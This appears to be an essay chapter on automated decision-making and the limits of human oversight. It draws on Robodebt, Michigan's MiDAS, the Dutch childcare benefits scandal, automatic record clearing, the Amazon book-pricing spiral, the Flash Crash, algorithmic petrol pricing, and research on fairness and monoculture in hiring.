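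Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked professionals in hiring and lending to make decisions with advice from an AI system, which was discriminatory in some cases and designed to be fair in others. The professionals were about as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, and they also brought their own prejudices to the decisions. So the people the AI Act would rely on to catch discrimination did not reliably catch it, even though discrimination is the kind of wrong lawmakers mention most often when they explain why a person should be involved.

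### When a person makes things worse

Ben Green argued in a 2022 article on government algorithms that rules requiring human oversight can be harmful, not just useless. The policies he examined generally assume that people can do things the evidence suggests they cannot, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong. An agency can then defend a bad system by pointing out that an official makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, the official gets the blame instead of the people who chose the system, despite having had little real power over the result.

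Weizenbaum thought that no one ended up responsible. On Green's account the result is worse, because responsibility falls on the person least able to change anything. In the tenancy case, this would be whoever posts the agency's letters.

Green wanted to shift the burden of proof to the agency, which would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and then produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight worked. People outside the agency could review both. This resembles Moor's demand for evidence of a computer's competence, except that Green also demanded such evidence about the person overseeing the computer.

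The argument is strong against oversight as a formality, but weaker against involving people at all. Removing the official would not improve a bad system, and if he stays, he might occasionally stop something outrageous. Green would answer that the agency should not be running the bad system, and might not be if it couldn't defend it by pointing to the official.

Djeffal similarly argues that human intervention is only one of the minimum safeguards in Article 22, and that an organisation must work out, while designing a system, which measures would really protect the people affected. If a tax office explained how its computer picked out suspicious returns, for example, cheats could use the explanation to avoid detection, so independent oversight might protect honest taxpayers better than transparency would. This approach is flexible, but it leaves much of the choice of safeguards to the organisation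 that wants to use the system, and an organisation in a hurry may well decide that involving a clerk is enough.

### Time, information and authority

Defenders of oversight can reply that these experiments mostly tested people who had little chance of succeeding, and that oversight works when people have time, information and authority. Cases where people caught a machine's error give this some support. The officers who rejected the false missile alarms had independent data, and so, apparently, did the few bail judges who improved on an algorithm. Commentators on Article 22 have looked for similar conditions. Djeffal lists some who ask whether the person was qualified and competent, and others who ask whether he actually influenced the result.

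Time is the easiest of the three to work out. Suppose the letting agency's computer refuses 400 applicants a day, and that 20 of them would get their flats if somebody knew their whole story. The agency gives one clerk eight hours to review the refusals. He has

480 minutes ÷ 400 = 1.2 minutes

for each, which is long enough to read the score and sign the letter. It takes about 15 minutes to telephone an applicant and find out what happened, so he could make 32 calls in the day. But nothing in the files shows him whom to call. If he chooses at random, he can expect to reach

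32 × 20/400 = 1.6

of the 20.

Now suppose that the agency tells everybody it refuses that they can ask for a review, and that 40 people do, including 15 of the 20. The clerk stops reading the other files and makes his 32 calls from among these. He can expect to reach

32 × 15/40 = 12

of them. He is the same clerk, working the same hours, and he finds more than seven times as many. The difference comes from the applicants, who know about their own lives and can tell him where to look. This is a reason to think that the Commission's first fear was the more useful one, and that a chance to be heard does more for judgement than a routine signature.

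The figures depend heavily on who asks. If only eight people do, including three of the 20, the clerk can hear them all in two hours, and the other 17 never get their flats. Some will not understand the letter, and some will assume that nobody can argue with a computer. The man who had been in hospital might not connect the refusal with a furniture shop he had paid in full a year before. A right to an explanation would help him, provided it covered the three payments and not just the score of 540.

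The clerk also needs the authority to overrule the score. Suppose he believes the story about the hospital and wants to give the man the flat. If he must write a report whenever he departs from the score, and gets into trouble whenever one of his exceptions falls behind with the rent, he will soon learn to agree with the computer. Nobody will trace the good tenants he turns away. An agency that wanted his judgement would have to accept some bad exceptions along with the good ones, and check both.

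All this costs money, and the agency bought the score to save money. Keeping the clerk at 1.2 minutes a file would be cheaper, and the agency could still call it human involvement unless a court looked closely at what he did in that time.

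## What happened when governments let computers decide about people?

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, went further than cutting a clerk's time to 1.2 minutes a file. The government wanted to issue debts to most of the welfare recipients it suspected of being overpaid without any official looking at their cases. Michigan did much the same to unemployed workers between 2013 and 2015, and the Dutch tax office used a risk-scoring program while looking for fraud in childcare benefits. Inquiries, auditors and courts have since examined all three systems, so the evidence about them is far better than what the early critics had.

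### Dividing a year by 26

Under Australian law, a person's benefit for each fortnight depends on what they earned in that fortnight. Recipients therefore reported their earnings to the Department of Human Services every fortnight, while employers reported to the tax office, often giving only an annual total. The department had compared the two sets of figures for years before Robodebt. If the figures differed, a compliance officer could read the file, contact the recipient and ask the employer for details. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year this way, so they concentrated on the ones most likely to involve a large overpayment.

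Robodebt treated the disagreement itself as evidence of a debt. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023), which reproduces the overview from the official inquiry's report, describes a process with roughly five steps.

1. The department's computer compared the employers' figures from the tax office with what recipients had declared.
2. If the figures differed, the recipient got a letter telling them to go online and explain.
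3. If they didn't reply, couldn't explain the difference or simply confirmed the employer's total, the computer divided that total evenly among the fortnights in the period.
4. Wherever the averaged income was more than the recipient could earn without losing benefit, the computer recorded an overpayment, and it could add a 10 per cent penalty.
5. The department took the money out of the person's current benefit or tax refund, or sent debt collectors.

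Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first six months of the year, or A$2,000 a fortnight. She then loses her job and earns nothing for the next six months, when she claims a benefit of A$600 a fortnight and correctly reports that she has no income. Her employer has told the tax office only that she earned A$26,000 that year, so the computer assigns her

A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000

for every fortnight. To keep the sums simple, suppose also that recipients can earn A$200 a fortnight freely and lose 50 cents of benefit for each dollar above that. An income of A$1,000 would then reduce her benefit by (1,000 − 200) × 0.5 = A$400.

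| | Each of the first 13 fortnights | Each of the last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| What averaging assigned to her | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None | A$600 |
| Benefit she could keep after averaging | None | A$200 |

The computer calculates that she was overpaid A$400 in each of 13 fortnights, a total of A$5,200, or A$5,720 with the penalty. She actually owes nothing. Averaging understated her income by A$1,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights and overstated it by A$1,000 in each of the rest. These errors cancel out over the year, but she claimed benefit only in the second half, when every error counted against her.

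Another woman might have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year and hidden it while claiming benefits. Her employer's total would be the same A$26,000, but she would owe the money. The two women are like the two men with identical credit files, one of whom had been in hospital. Unlike the letting agency, though, the Australian department had more information. It chose to rely on the annual total even though it held the first woman's own fortnightly reports and had legal powers to ask her employer for more.

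Peter Whiteford, a professor of public policy who analysed the government's data for the inquiry, found that almost nobody on income support who had earnings had a completely stable income, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*. Officials also had a warning from their own pilot in 2015, when only about 40 per cent of recipients made contact. The inquiry concluded that, if the full scheme went the same way, 60 per cent of its cases would end in debts that were probably inaccurate. The outcome was worse, as 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system by 27 January 2017, had debts that came from averaging. A few of them may have had steady incomes, so this isn't quite an error rate.

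### The people who could have stopped it

The recipient had the first chance to correct the mistake, if she could find her payslips. The department asked about earnings from up to five years earlier, although its website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed, and some letters went to old addresses. Officials left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. Nobody warned a recipient who truthfully confirmed that she had earned A$26,000 that year that the computer would then average it.

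The department's staff could have noticed that a debt made no sense, but a whistleblower said that officers were "not allowed to check the results of the automated system" against evidence people had already supplied. The account appears in *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, a selection from the inquiry's report by the campaign group Self Employed Australia. The minister's response was to dismiss the claims as incorrect, although the department was bringing in a manual check.

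Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was in charge of welfare policy, raised the central problem in late 2014, before the scheme began. They advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging and said that no new legislation was necessary. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, asked about the legal position. Officials produced a new in-house opinion that supported averaging and gave a false explanation of why the old one no longer applied. The Ombudsman then reported that the debts the system raised were accurate, based on the information available, and ministers used this report to answer their critics.

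Members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals set aside a number of debts because averaging alone could not prove what somebody had earned in a particular fortnight. The early critics wanted people to exercise this kind of judgement, and it helped those who appealed. But the department corrected only those cases, did not appeal against the decisions, and went on averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish the decisions, so other recipients had little chance of learning about them.

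The government gave way only after two recipients took it to the Federal Court and the Solicitor-General, its senior legal adviser, told it in September 2019 that averaged income alone could not establish a debt. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts that the inquiry put at A$1.751 billion. The inquiry knew of a number of people who had died by suicide after they were accused of owing money under the scheme.

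Compensation is still under way. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* reports that the government paid about A$112 million in 2022 and that the Federal Court approved another A$475 million on 23 June 2026. According to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026), about 125,000 registered claimants will share the new sum, an average of A$3,800 each. Those who ask for an individual assessment may have to wait until mid-2028 or later. Ministers have also promised legislation to stop the welfare system from counting the compensation as income. The New Daily puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, whereas the budget package that contained Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

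### Ninety-three wrong accusations in a hundred

Michigan's unemployment agency was also short of money when it automated. Michigan Public (2011) reported an audit that put the cost of the agency's mistakes and missed fraud at $260 million, and the state had borrowed almost $4 billion from the federal government to pay claims. In October 2013 the agency introduced MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System. Steve Gray, a law professor who helped unemployed workers with their claims, told Michigan Public (2015) that the system had replaced human adjudicators.

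In 2019, a federal appeals court ruled in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, a lawsuit against state officials and the suppliers of MiDAS, and summarised the claimants' allegations. They said MiDAS compared workers' claims with employers' records and sent an online questionnaire when it found a discrepancy. If the worker did not answer in time, it recorded fraud. Many of those workers had stopped claiming and no longer looked at their online accounts. The claimants also said that MiDAS sometimes spread earnings evenly over a period, much as Robodebt did.

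The agency could then demand the benefit back, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount. A worker who had received $2,000 could owe $10,000 before interest, and the agency could take it from her wages or tax refund. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reported that innocent people had faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars, and that auditors wanted the agency to explain its accusations better.

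MiDAS ran without human backup until 7 August 2015 and examined cases from as far back as 2007. Government Technology reports that the agency has acknowledged falsely accusing about 20,000 people in that time. According to the Associated Press (2017), a state review found that about 93 per cent of the computer's fraud accusations were wrong. That figure doesn't cover all claims, since MiDAS never accused most claimants of fraud.

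The agency also reviewed about 28,000 fraud findings that had involved some human work. Government Technology describes the error rate in these as lower but still significant. People may have prevented some false accusations, but the agency didn't assign cases to staff at random, so those cases may have been different to begin with. Staff who worked from the same records and the same definition of fraud could easily repeat the computer's mistake.

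In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held that people could sue the state for damages if it had taken their property without due process. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement, which a court approved in early 2024. Those affected had waited nearly nine years, according to the University of Michigan's science and technology policy programme (STPP, 2024).

### Every euro back

The Dutch childcare benefit scandal depended less on computers than the other two cases did. Parents received an allowance towards the cost of childcare, and the tax office later checked whether they had qualified. From 2013 it also used a program that learned from earlier applications to give each new one a risk score. Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* found that the score depended partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. An official reviewed the applications with the highest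 scores, but the program gave no reasons for them. Other parents came under suspicion because investigators distrusted the agency that had arranged their childcare.

People were mostly responsible for what happened next. From 2012 the tax authorities treated parents as fraudsters if they had filled in a form incorrectly or paid too little of their own share of the costs, according to NL Times' *Parents faced 'unprecedented injustice' for years in childcare subsidy scandal* (2020). Parents lost the allowance without being told why, and dual nationality was itself a reason for suspicion. Suppose a year of childcare costs €12,000, of which the state pays €11,000 and the parents should pay €1,000. If the parents paid only €900, under the Dutch rule they could have to repay the whole €11,000, where a reasonable official might ask for the missing €100. The country's highest administrative court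 accepted this until October 2019.

Tens of thousands of parents were wrongly accused and told to repay money. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) describes one couple whom the tax office ordered to repay €1,500 a month, more than the wife earned. When they fell behind, penalties raised the debt from €30,000 to €170,000, and the authorities took their two daughters into care.

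Estimates of how many children the authorities removed have grown. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) gives more than 1,600, the article about the couple gives 3,104, and NL Times' *Dutch child benefits scandal led to thousands of forced family separations* gives at least 3,532, from a later inquiry. Some of these children might have gone into care anyway, because families in trouble are more likely to make mistakes on forms. But the later inquiry concluded that the scandal played a central part in the removals. The harm has been very hard to reverse, and by early 2024, of 722 families who had asked for help, 30 had obtained more visits and 23 had children back at home.

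The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021, and the state promised affected parents at least €30,000 each. The data protection authority later fined the tax office €2.75 million for unlawfully using nationality. Officials had reviewed the applications that the risk program selected, so the tax office could have argued that these decisions did not rest solely on automated processing. But an official who receives a name without a reason is poorly placed to disagree, and the repayment rule left little room for mercy even if he did.

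### Did the computers exclude human values?

Weizenbaum would probably have thought that all three cases confirmed his fears, and they do show what can happen when an organisation stops asking people about their circumstances. But people made most of the decisions that caused the harm. Ministers wanted savings, officials hid legal advice, and departments and courts accepted that accused people should have to prove their innocence. On this view, the machines still reflected human values, though they were the harsh values of the people in charge.

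Australia provides a great deal of evidence for this explanation. Scott Morrison, the minister who authorised the proposal's development, had said he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". The inquiry heard that welfare fraud was minuscule, according to the *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (Attorney-General's Department, 2023). In 2015 the department also ran a version of the scheme in which officers handled the cases manually, and they too relied on the tax office's totals to raise debts against people who did not respond. The rule could therefore do harm without an automated system.

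The Dutch evidence supports the same conclusion. The 2024 parliamentary inquiry blamed the cabinet, parliament, the tax authority and the judges, in what it called a hardened political and social climate, according to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people”* (2024). A judge who upheld a demand for €11,000 over a missing €100 had ample time, information and authority.

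Responsibility also did not disappear, although Weizenbaum expected it to. Anyone could understand Robodebt's central rule, which divided a year's pay by 26, and investigators could find out who had concealed what. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concluded that one senior official had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the other department in 2015, and that another had done so by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It found that four others, including Morrison, had not engaged in corrupt conduct. But holding people responsible took more than ten years and several inquiries, and the commission did not refer either official for prosecution because too little evidence was admissible in a criminal court.

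Computers still greatly increased the harm these values could do. The government planned to examine 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. At the old rate of 20,000 a year, compliance officers would have needed about 43 years. After September 2016 the department sent out 20,000 notices a week, enough to cover them all in about 43 weeks. The department had a reason to choose its cases carefully when each one used up an officer's time. Once accusations took almost no staff time, it could pursue people whose debts were too small to be worth collecting, or who had no debts.

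Robodebt also depended less on the staff's agreement, as Mumford had expected of automation. Many employees objected, but managers ignored them and the program kept sending notices. The department might have found it harder to keep going if a thousand officers had needed to sign those debts, though the Dutch case is a reason to doubt this.

Officials measured success by the number of reviews completed and the money saved, according to the inquiry. Wiener's bottle factory had a similar fault, but its owner didn't know he was going bankrupt. The government had been warned, because lawyers, tribunal members, welfare groups and the department's own staff all told it what was wrong, so a better-stated objective would have helped only if the people in charge had wanted one.

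The strong claim, that a chain of machines contains no human values, is therefore wrong about all three systems. The weak claim, that nobody can revise the designers' values for the case at hand, fits them much better. The inquiry, quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, described Robodebt's automation as business rules "with no ability to move outside of specific and defined action". The designers' values also differed from those in the law. Parliament had tied benefits to each fortnight's income so that people would get help when they needed it most. Averaging defeated that purpose, and because the Cabinet proposal didn't mention averaging, ministers approved the change without a public argument about it.

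This makes some of the inquiry's remedies more useful than they might seem. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments explain their automated systems in plain language, publish the rules and give people a clear way to seek review. It also recommended a body to monitor and audit such systems. If the department had published the averaging rule in 2015, a part-time worker with a calculator could have shown what was wrong with it. Terry Carney, a former tribunal member whose earlier article had helped persuade officials to seek outside legal advice, is less hopeful. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, he argues that the reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the more powerful structural causes of such schemes. Even with the reforms, a government that regards welfare recipients mainly as a cost can publish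 a harsh rule and apply it lawfully.

### Clearing criminal records

Michigan has also used automation to help people who struggled with its bureaucracy. For many years, someone with an old conviction could ask a court to set it aside, so that it would no longer appear in most background checks. The applicant had to find out about the law, collect documents, give fingerprints and usually attend a hearing. The law professors J. J. Prescott and Sonja Starr studied the state's records and reported in 2020 that only 6.5 per cent of eligible people obtained this relief within five years of qualifying. Most of the people who could have benefited never came before a judge, however well the judges may have decided the cases they heard.

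Michigan passed a law in 2020 to clear some older convictions automatically, and the system began running in April 2023. A program searches the state's records for convictions that meet fixed conditions, such as the type of offence and the years since the sentence, and marks them as set aside. Officials expected it to clear at least one conviction for more than a million people. Nobody has to apply, and people whose offences fall outside the automatic rules may still be able to ask a court.

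Like Robodebt, this system applies a rule to old records without anyone talking to the person affected. But Australians who didn't respond could end up with a debt, while people in Michigan can end up with a clean record without doing anything. A database can also show that someone's last sentence was ten years ago much more reliably than an annual income total can show what she earned in one fortnight. A mistake in Michigan doesn't take money from a person who has none, though it can still hurt someone, for instance if the program wrongly clears a conviction that an employer needed to know about.

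This system applies a kind of mercy, a value the early critics thought machines would leave out. Lawmakers decided in advance that people who had stayed out of trouble for long enough should have another chance. A judge can show a more personal mercy by listening to somebody who has changed, which the program cannot do. But the program also cannot refuse someone because of his race or because he speaks badly in court, and he doesn't have to take a day off work.

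The evidence that clearing records improves people's lives comes mostly from the older system. Prescott and Starr found that people's wages rose by more than a fifth on average within about a year, and that few of them committed new crimes. But those people had applied and a judge had approved them, so they may have been more determined than most, or already on their way to a better job. The gains could well be smaller for a million people who did nothing. Some may not know their record is clear, and will go on avoiding jobs that ask about convictions. Others may find that a landlord can still see the conviction, because companies that sell background checks keep their own copies of court records and don't always update them.

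## What happens when ordinary programs feed one another and no one checks?

The officials who ran Robodebt had been warned about it, but in markets, programs belonging to different firms can produce a result that none of the owners wanted or even knew about. One case from 2011 is small enough to follow from beginning to end.

### A book about flies

That spring, a researcher in a Berkeley laboratory searched Amazon for *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work of developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91. The biologist Michael Eisen, who headed the laboratory, thought it was a joke. When he looked again the next day, both new copies had risen to nearly $2.8 million. Eisen describes in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* how he kept reloading the page until he had worked out the sellers' rules.

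One seller, profnath, changed its price once a day to 0.9983 times the price of the other, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook's price changed to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. A full round therefore multiplied both prices by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

Suppose bordeebook had started at $40. Its price would have been about $51 after one round, $431 after ten and $50,000 after thirty. At one round a day, it would have reached $19 million after 55 days and $24 million after 56. Eisen doesn't give the real starting price, but the last part of the climb fits the rule closely. He saw the more expensive copy at $3,536,675.57, and eight more rounds would take that to about $23.7 million, where the price peaked on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because somebody there had noticed. Bordeebook's price soon changed to $134.97, which is 1.270589 times as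 much, so its program was evidently still running.

Both rules make sense. The first seller wanted to offer the cheapest new copy by a tiny margin. Eisen guesses that bordeebook did not own the book and hoped that some customers would pay extra to buy from a seller with far more good reviews. If one did, bordeebook would have to buy a copy elsewhere and send it on, and the 27 per cent would cover its costs. Such rules were not unusual. Hern (2012), in *Sellers on Amazon use automatic tools which pushed a book on flies*, quotes a Financial Times report that software let Amazon sellers set rules such as always pricing $1 below their rivals.

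Each rule used only the other seller's price, so the book's worth and whether anyone was buying it had no effect. The price could hold steady only if the two multipliers had a product of exactly 1. If both sellers had used 0.9983, the price would have halved about every 200 rounds.

The owners had plenty of time to look at a public web page, so Wiener's argument about speed doesn't apply here. Like the owner of the bottle factory, they didn't look. A maximum price would have stopped the climb, but neither seller had set one.

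### The Flash Crash

Something similar had happened a year earlier, with far more money and in far less time. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of leading American shares fell nearly 1,000 points and quickly recovered much of the loss. According to CNNMoney (2010), the fall briefly erased $1 trillion in market value. The official account is the report *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulate American futures and shares. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited version of the report's summary.

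Much of the trouble was in the E-Mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Investors use it to insure against a fall in the whole market. They were already nervous that day about Greece's debts, and the value of the orders waiting to buy E-Minis had dropped from nearly $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The report did not name the company, but the Los Angeles Times (2010) wrote that officials had confirmed it was Waddell & Reed.

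The program's target was 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. For an earlier large sale, the company had entered some orders by hand and used programs that took price and time into account, and selling the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours. This time, selling the same number took 20 minutes. The report observes that a customer with a large trade must choose "how much human judgment is involved", and the company chose to involve very little in this sale.

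The company used trading volume to judge how much the market could absorb, which is normally reasonable because heavy trading means plenty of buyers. But the likely first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell very fast and avoid holding much for long. Once these firms had bought about 3,300 more contracts than they had sold, they started selling, and soon they were largely trading with one another.

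Suppose 100,000 contracts change hands in one minute, so the program sells 9,000 in the next. If the fast traders pass the same contracts back and forth until the volume reaches 200,000, the program sells 18,000, although no new buyer wants to keep any. Something like this happened on a larger scale. In the 14 seconds before 2:45:27 p.m., high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. The E-Mini fell by more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes, and the orders waiting to buy it shrank to about $58 million.

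At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which ran the market, stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders but could not complete a trade (Institute for Financial Markets [IFM], 2011). Some of the pressure to sell eased and more buyers came forward. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon rose. The mutual fund's program kept selling until about 2:51, but buyers had returned and the recovery continued.

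Individual shares had a separate crisis. Many firms had programmed their trading systems to stop if prices moved too far, so that staff could find out what was happening. Some staff feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Some firms went back to trading by hand, but could cover only a few shares because volume had risen nearly tenfold. A significant number of firms withdrew altogether. Orders kept arriving, and for some shares the only prices left were "stub quotes", absurd prices that dealers post because they must quote something. Some shares therefore sold for as little as a penny, and others for as much as $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent above or below those at 2:40.

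These firms had stopped their machines to let a person think, as advocates of human oversight recommend, but the other machines kept trading. The exchange's five-second pause was too short for a person to think, but it worked better because it stopped everyone in the market at once.

### Arguments about the cause

The exchange defended the mutual fund, saying that the sale was legitimate insurance and made up only 1.3 per cent of the day's trading in the contract and less than 9 per cent of the trading while the sale lasted. But the $4.1 billion sale was larger than the $2.65 billion of buy orders that were waiting just before it began. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, concluded in *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010) that "there was no one culprit".

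*High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) lists some of the other explanations academics have offered. In one, prices become less informative as buyers and sellers withdraw, which makes more of them withdraw. In another, fast traders process news before slower ones can, so the slower ones risk trading at out-of-date prices.

Another explanation blames the trader Navinder Sarao. *On Detecting Spoofing Strategies in High Frequency Trading* (2020) describes the accusation that he made the crash worse by placing thousands of E-Mini orders, changing them repeatedly and then cancelling them. Spoofing means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them, which can make other traders believe in buyers or sellers who don't exist. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) puts his profit that day at $900,000 and reports, without endorsing, an argument that he triggered the crash.

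Most of these explanations are compatible. False orders could have driven buyers away before the big sale started, so that the sale did more damage than it would have on a quiet day. If Sarao did contribute, he deliberately fed the machines false information, as officials did with the bombing records from Cambodia. He would be responsible for that, but not for the rule to sell 9 per cent of the volume at any price or for the stub quotes.

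The dispute also lends unexpected support to Weizenbaum's argument about incomprehensible programs. The mutual fund's rule fits in one sentence and was not a patchwork. Investigators had detailed trading records and interviewed many of the firms, yet specialists still could not agree on how much each firm's behaviour had mattered. A combination of programs can be hard to explain even if every program in it is simple. Smaller crashes are common, and *Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes* (2017) notes that they usually affect one share at a time and that people dispute their causes too.

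### German petrol stations

Pricing programs can also affect one another without producing anything that looks absurd. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), describe the method in an earlier article with the same title.

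The researchers did not know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred this from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. They measured how often the price changed in a day, how fast it followed competitors' changes, and how it responded to crude oil costs and local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures changed sharply within four weeks. About a fifth of stations qualified, mostly in the summer of 2017. Stations that bought the software might have been about to raise their margins anyway, so the researchers based their estimates on how many other stations of the same brand had adopted it, which probably reflected help from the brand's head office.

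They found that adoption raised margins, the difference between price and cost, by roughly 15 per cent, but not at stations without a local competitor. In places with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and then by almost 40 per cent compared with places where none had. For a station that makes 8 cents on a litre, an increase of that size adds about 3 cents to the price.

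This could happen without any agreement. Suppose two stations each sell 1,000 litres an hour at a margin of 10 cents a litre, so each makes €100 an hour. One cuts its price by 2 cents and attracts 500 litres of its neighbour's trade. It now makes 1,500 × €0.08 = €120 an hour, until the neighbour notices and matches the cut, after which both make €80. If the neighbour takes all afternoon to notice, the cut may be worth making. If a program matches it within minutes, the first station gains almost nothing and then loses €20 an hour, so it has no reason to cut its price.

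The data fit this explanation. Where every station had adopted the software, stations became more likely to lower their prices immediately after a competitor's cut, but no more likely to respond to an increase. The researchers had used faster responses to identify adopters, which partly accounts for the faster responses they found, but that would not explain why only the response to cuts changed. The evidence is still indirect. The researchers could not see which software each station used or whether neighbours had bought the same one, and they knew of no direct evidence that any company had broken the law.

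The petrol stations differ from the bottle factory because their owners got what they wanted. Drivers paid for it, and no program's objective included their interests. People normally rely on competition as the customers' watchdog, in Lindblom's sense, but here it failed. A German law that requires stations to disclose their prices was meant to help drivers, but it probably made matters worse by letting each program monitor competitors perfectly.

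Competition law in most countries forbids companies to agree on prices, but these companies may not have communicated. Clark and Ershov point out, however, that software has the advantage of written pricing rules. A regulator could run a program against simulated competitors to see whether it punishes every price cut, which it couldn't do with a petrol station manager.

### Two fair advertisements

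The letting agency, the bureau and the shop in the tenancy case could each pass an inspection while the man still went without a flat. Dwork and Ilvento proved a similar result mathematically in *Fairness Under Composition* (2018). They call a system fair if people who are similar for its purpose have similar chances. An employer's program that advertises a job must therefore treat equally qualified people alike, and a shop's program must treat people who are equally likely to buy alike.

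Suppose a web page has space for one advertisement. The employer's program bids for 80 per cent of qualified people, men and women alike. A seller of household goods bids for half of the women in some group and a tenth of the men, because the women there are more likely to buy. If the seller always pays more and the two programs bid independently, a qualified person sees the job only when the seller has not bid:

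woman: (1 − 0.5) × 0.8 = 0.40

man: (1 − 0.1) × 0.8 = 0.72

Each program is fair for its own purpose, yet a qualified man is nearly twice as likely as a qualified woman to see the job. Dwork and Ilvento showed that for any two nontrivial purposes of this kind, some fair programs become unfair when they compete, no matter how the page settles ties. Testing each program separately therefore cannot show whether the whole system is fair, although fair programs do not always combine badly.

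An employer who notices the gap may try to close it by bidding more for women. But if the seller mainly wants to reach new mothers and will outbid anyone for them, the employer's higher bids may only reach more women without children. Its figures for men and women then come out equal, but mothers still don't see the job. The employer may not even be allowed to record who is a parent, so the relevant fact may be missing from the record, as with the hospital stay.

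Dwork and Ilvento also give a remedy that the page's owner can apply without changing either program. The owner picks one advertiser at random and then follows that advertiser's rule. If both advertisers are equally likely to be picked, the man and the woman each have a 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 chance of seeing the job, but the woman is no better off than before and the space is often empty. If the owner picks the employer nine times in ten, both have a 0.72 chance, but the owner loses most of its income from household goods. Fairness between the two is easy to program, but somebody still has to decide who bears the loss.

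### When every employer buys the same ranking

Firms that buy the same program can make the same mistakes, even if their programs pass nothing to one another. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) analysed two firms that each want to hire one person from the same applicants. Each firm can use its own recruiter or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and the second takes the highest-ranked applicant left on its list. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under certain conditions, both firms will rationally choose the algorithm even though both would do better if both used their less accurate recruiters.

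In an invented example, two recruiters and an algorithm each rank a pool of many ordinary applicants and one outstanding one. In 100 rounds of hiring, each recruiter ranks the outstanding applicant first in 50. The algorithm ranks her first in 60, second in 12 and lower in 28. All three make their mistakes independently.

If both firms use recruiters, the first hires the candidate in 50 of 100 rounds and the second hires her in half of the rest, so she gets a job in 75. If both use the algorithm, they hire the top two people on the same list, and she gets a job in only 72, because neither firm has a separate assessment to correct the algorithm when it ranks her too low.

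Neither firm can do better by dropping the algorithm alone. When both use it, each hires her in 36 rounds on average. If one firm went back to its recruiter, it would hire her in 25 of the 50 rounds in which it chose first. When it chose second, she would still be available in 20 rounds, and the recruiter would find her in 10 of them. The total would be 35, so the firm would keep the algorithm, even though each firm would average 37.5 if both gave it up.

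The effect disappears if the algorithm is good enough. If it had put her first in 70 rounds and second in 12, both firms should have bought it. In some of Kleinberg and Raghavan's models, sharing a ranking makes no difference or even helps. The losses in their examples are modest, at about 4 per cent in one and less than a fifth of 1 per cent in another with three firms. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) later proved that firms choosing for themselves always get at least half the value of the best possible arrangement, provided that each source of advice is more likely to put any two applicants in the right order than the wrong one. They call this reassuring. The guarantee is about the worst case, though losing half the value would still be a very large loss.

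These calculations count only the quality of the people hired, but an applicant cares more about whether anyone will hire her. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) describes how one employer after another rejected Kyle Behm. He eventually learned that they all used the same algorithm, which had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) gives the first large-scale evidence from real hiring, using models that the company pymetrics supplied to many employers. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4 per cent did not pass the screening for any of them.

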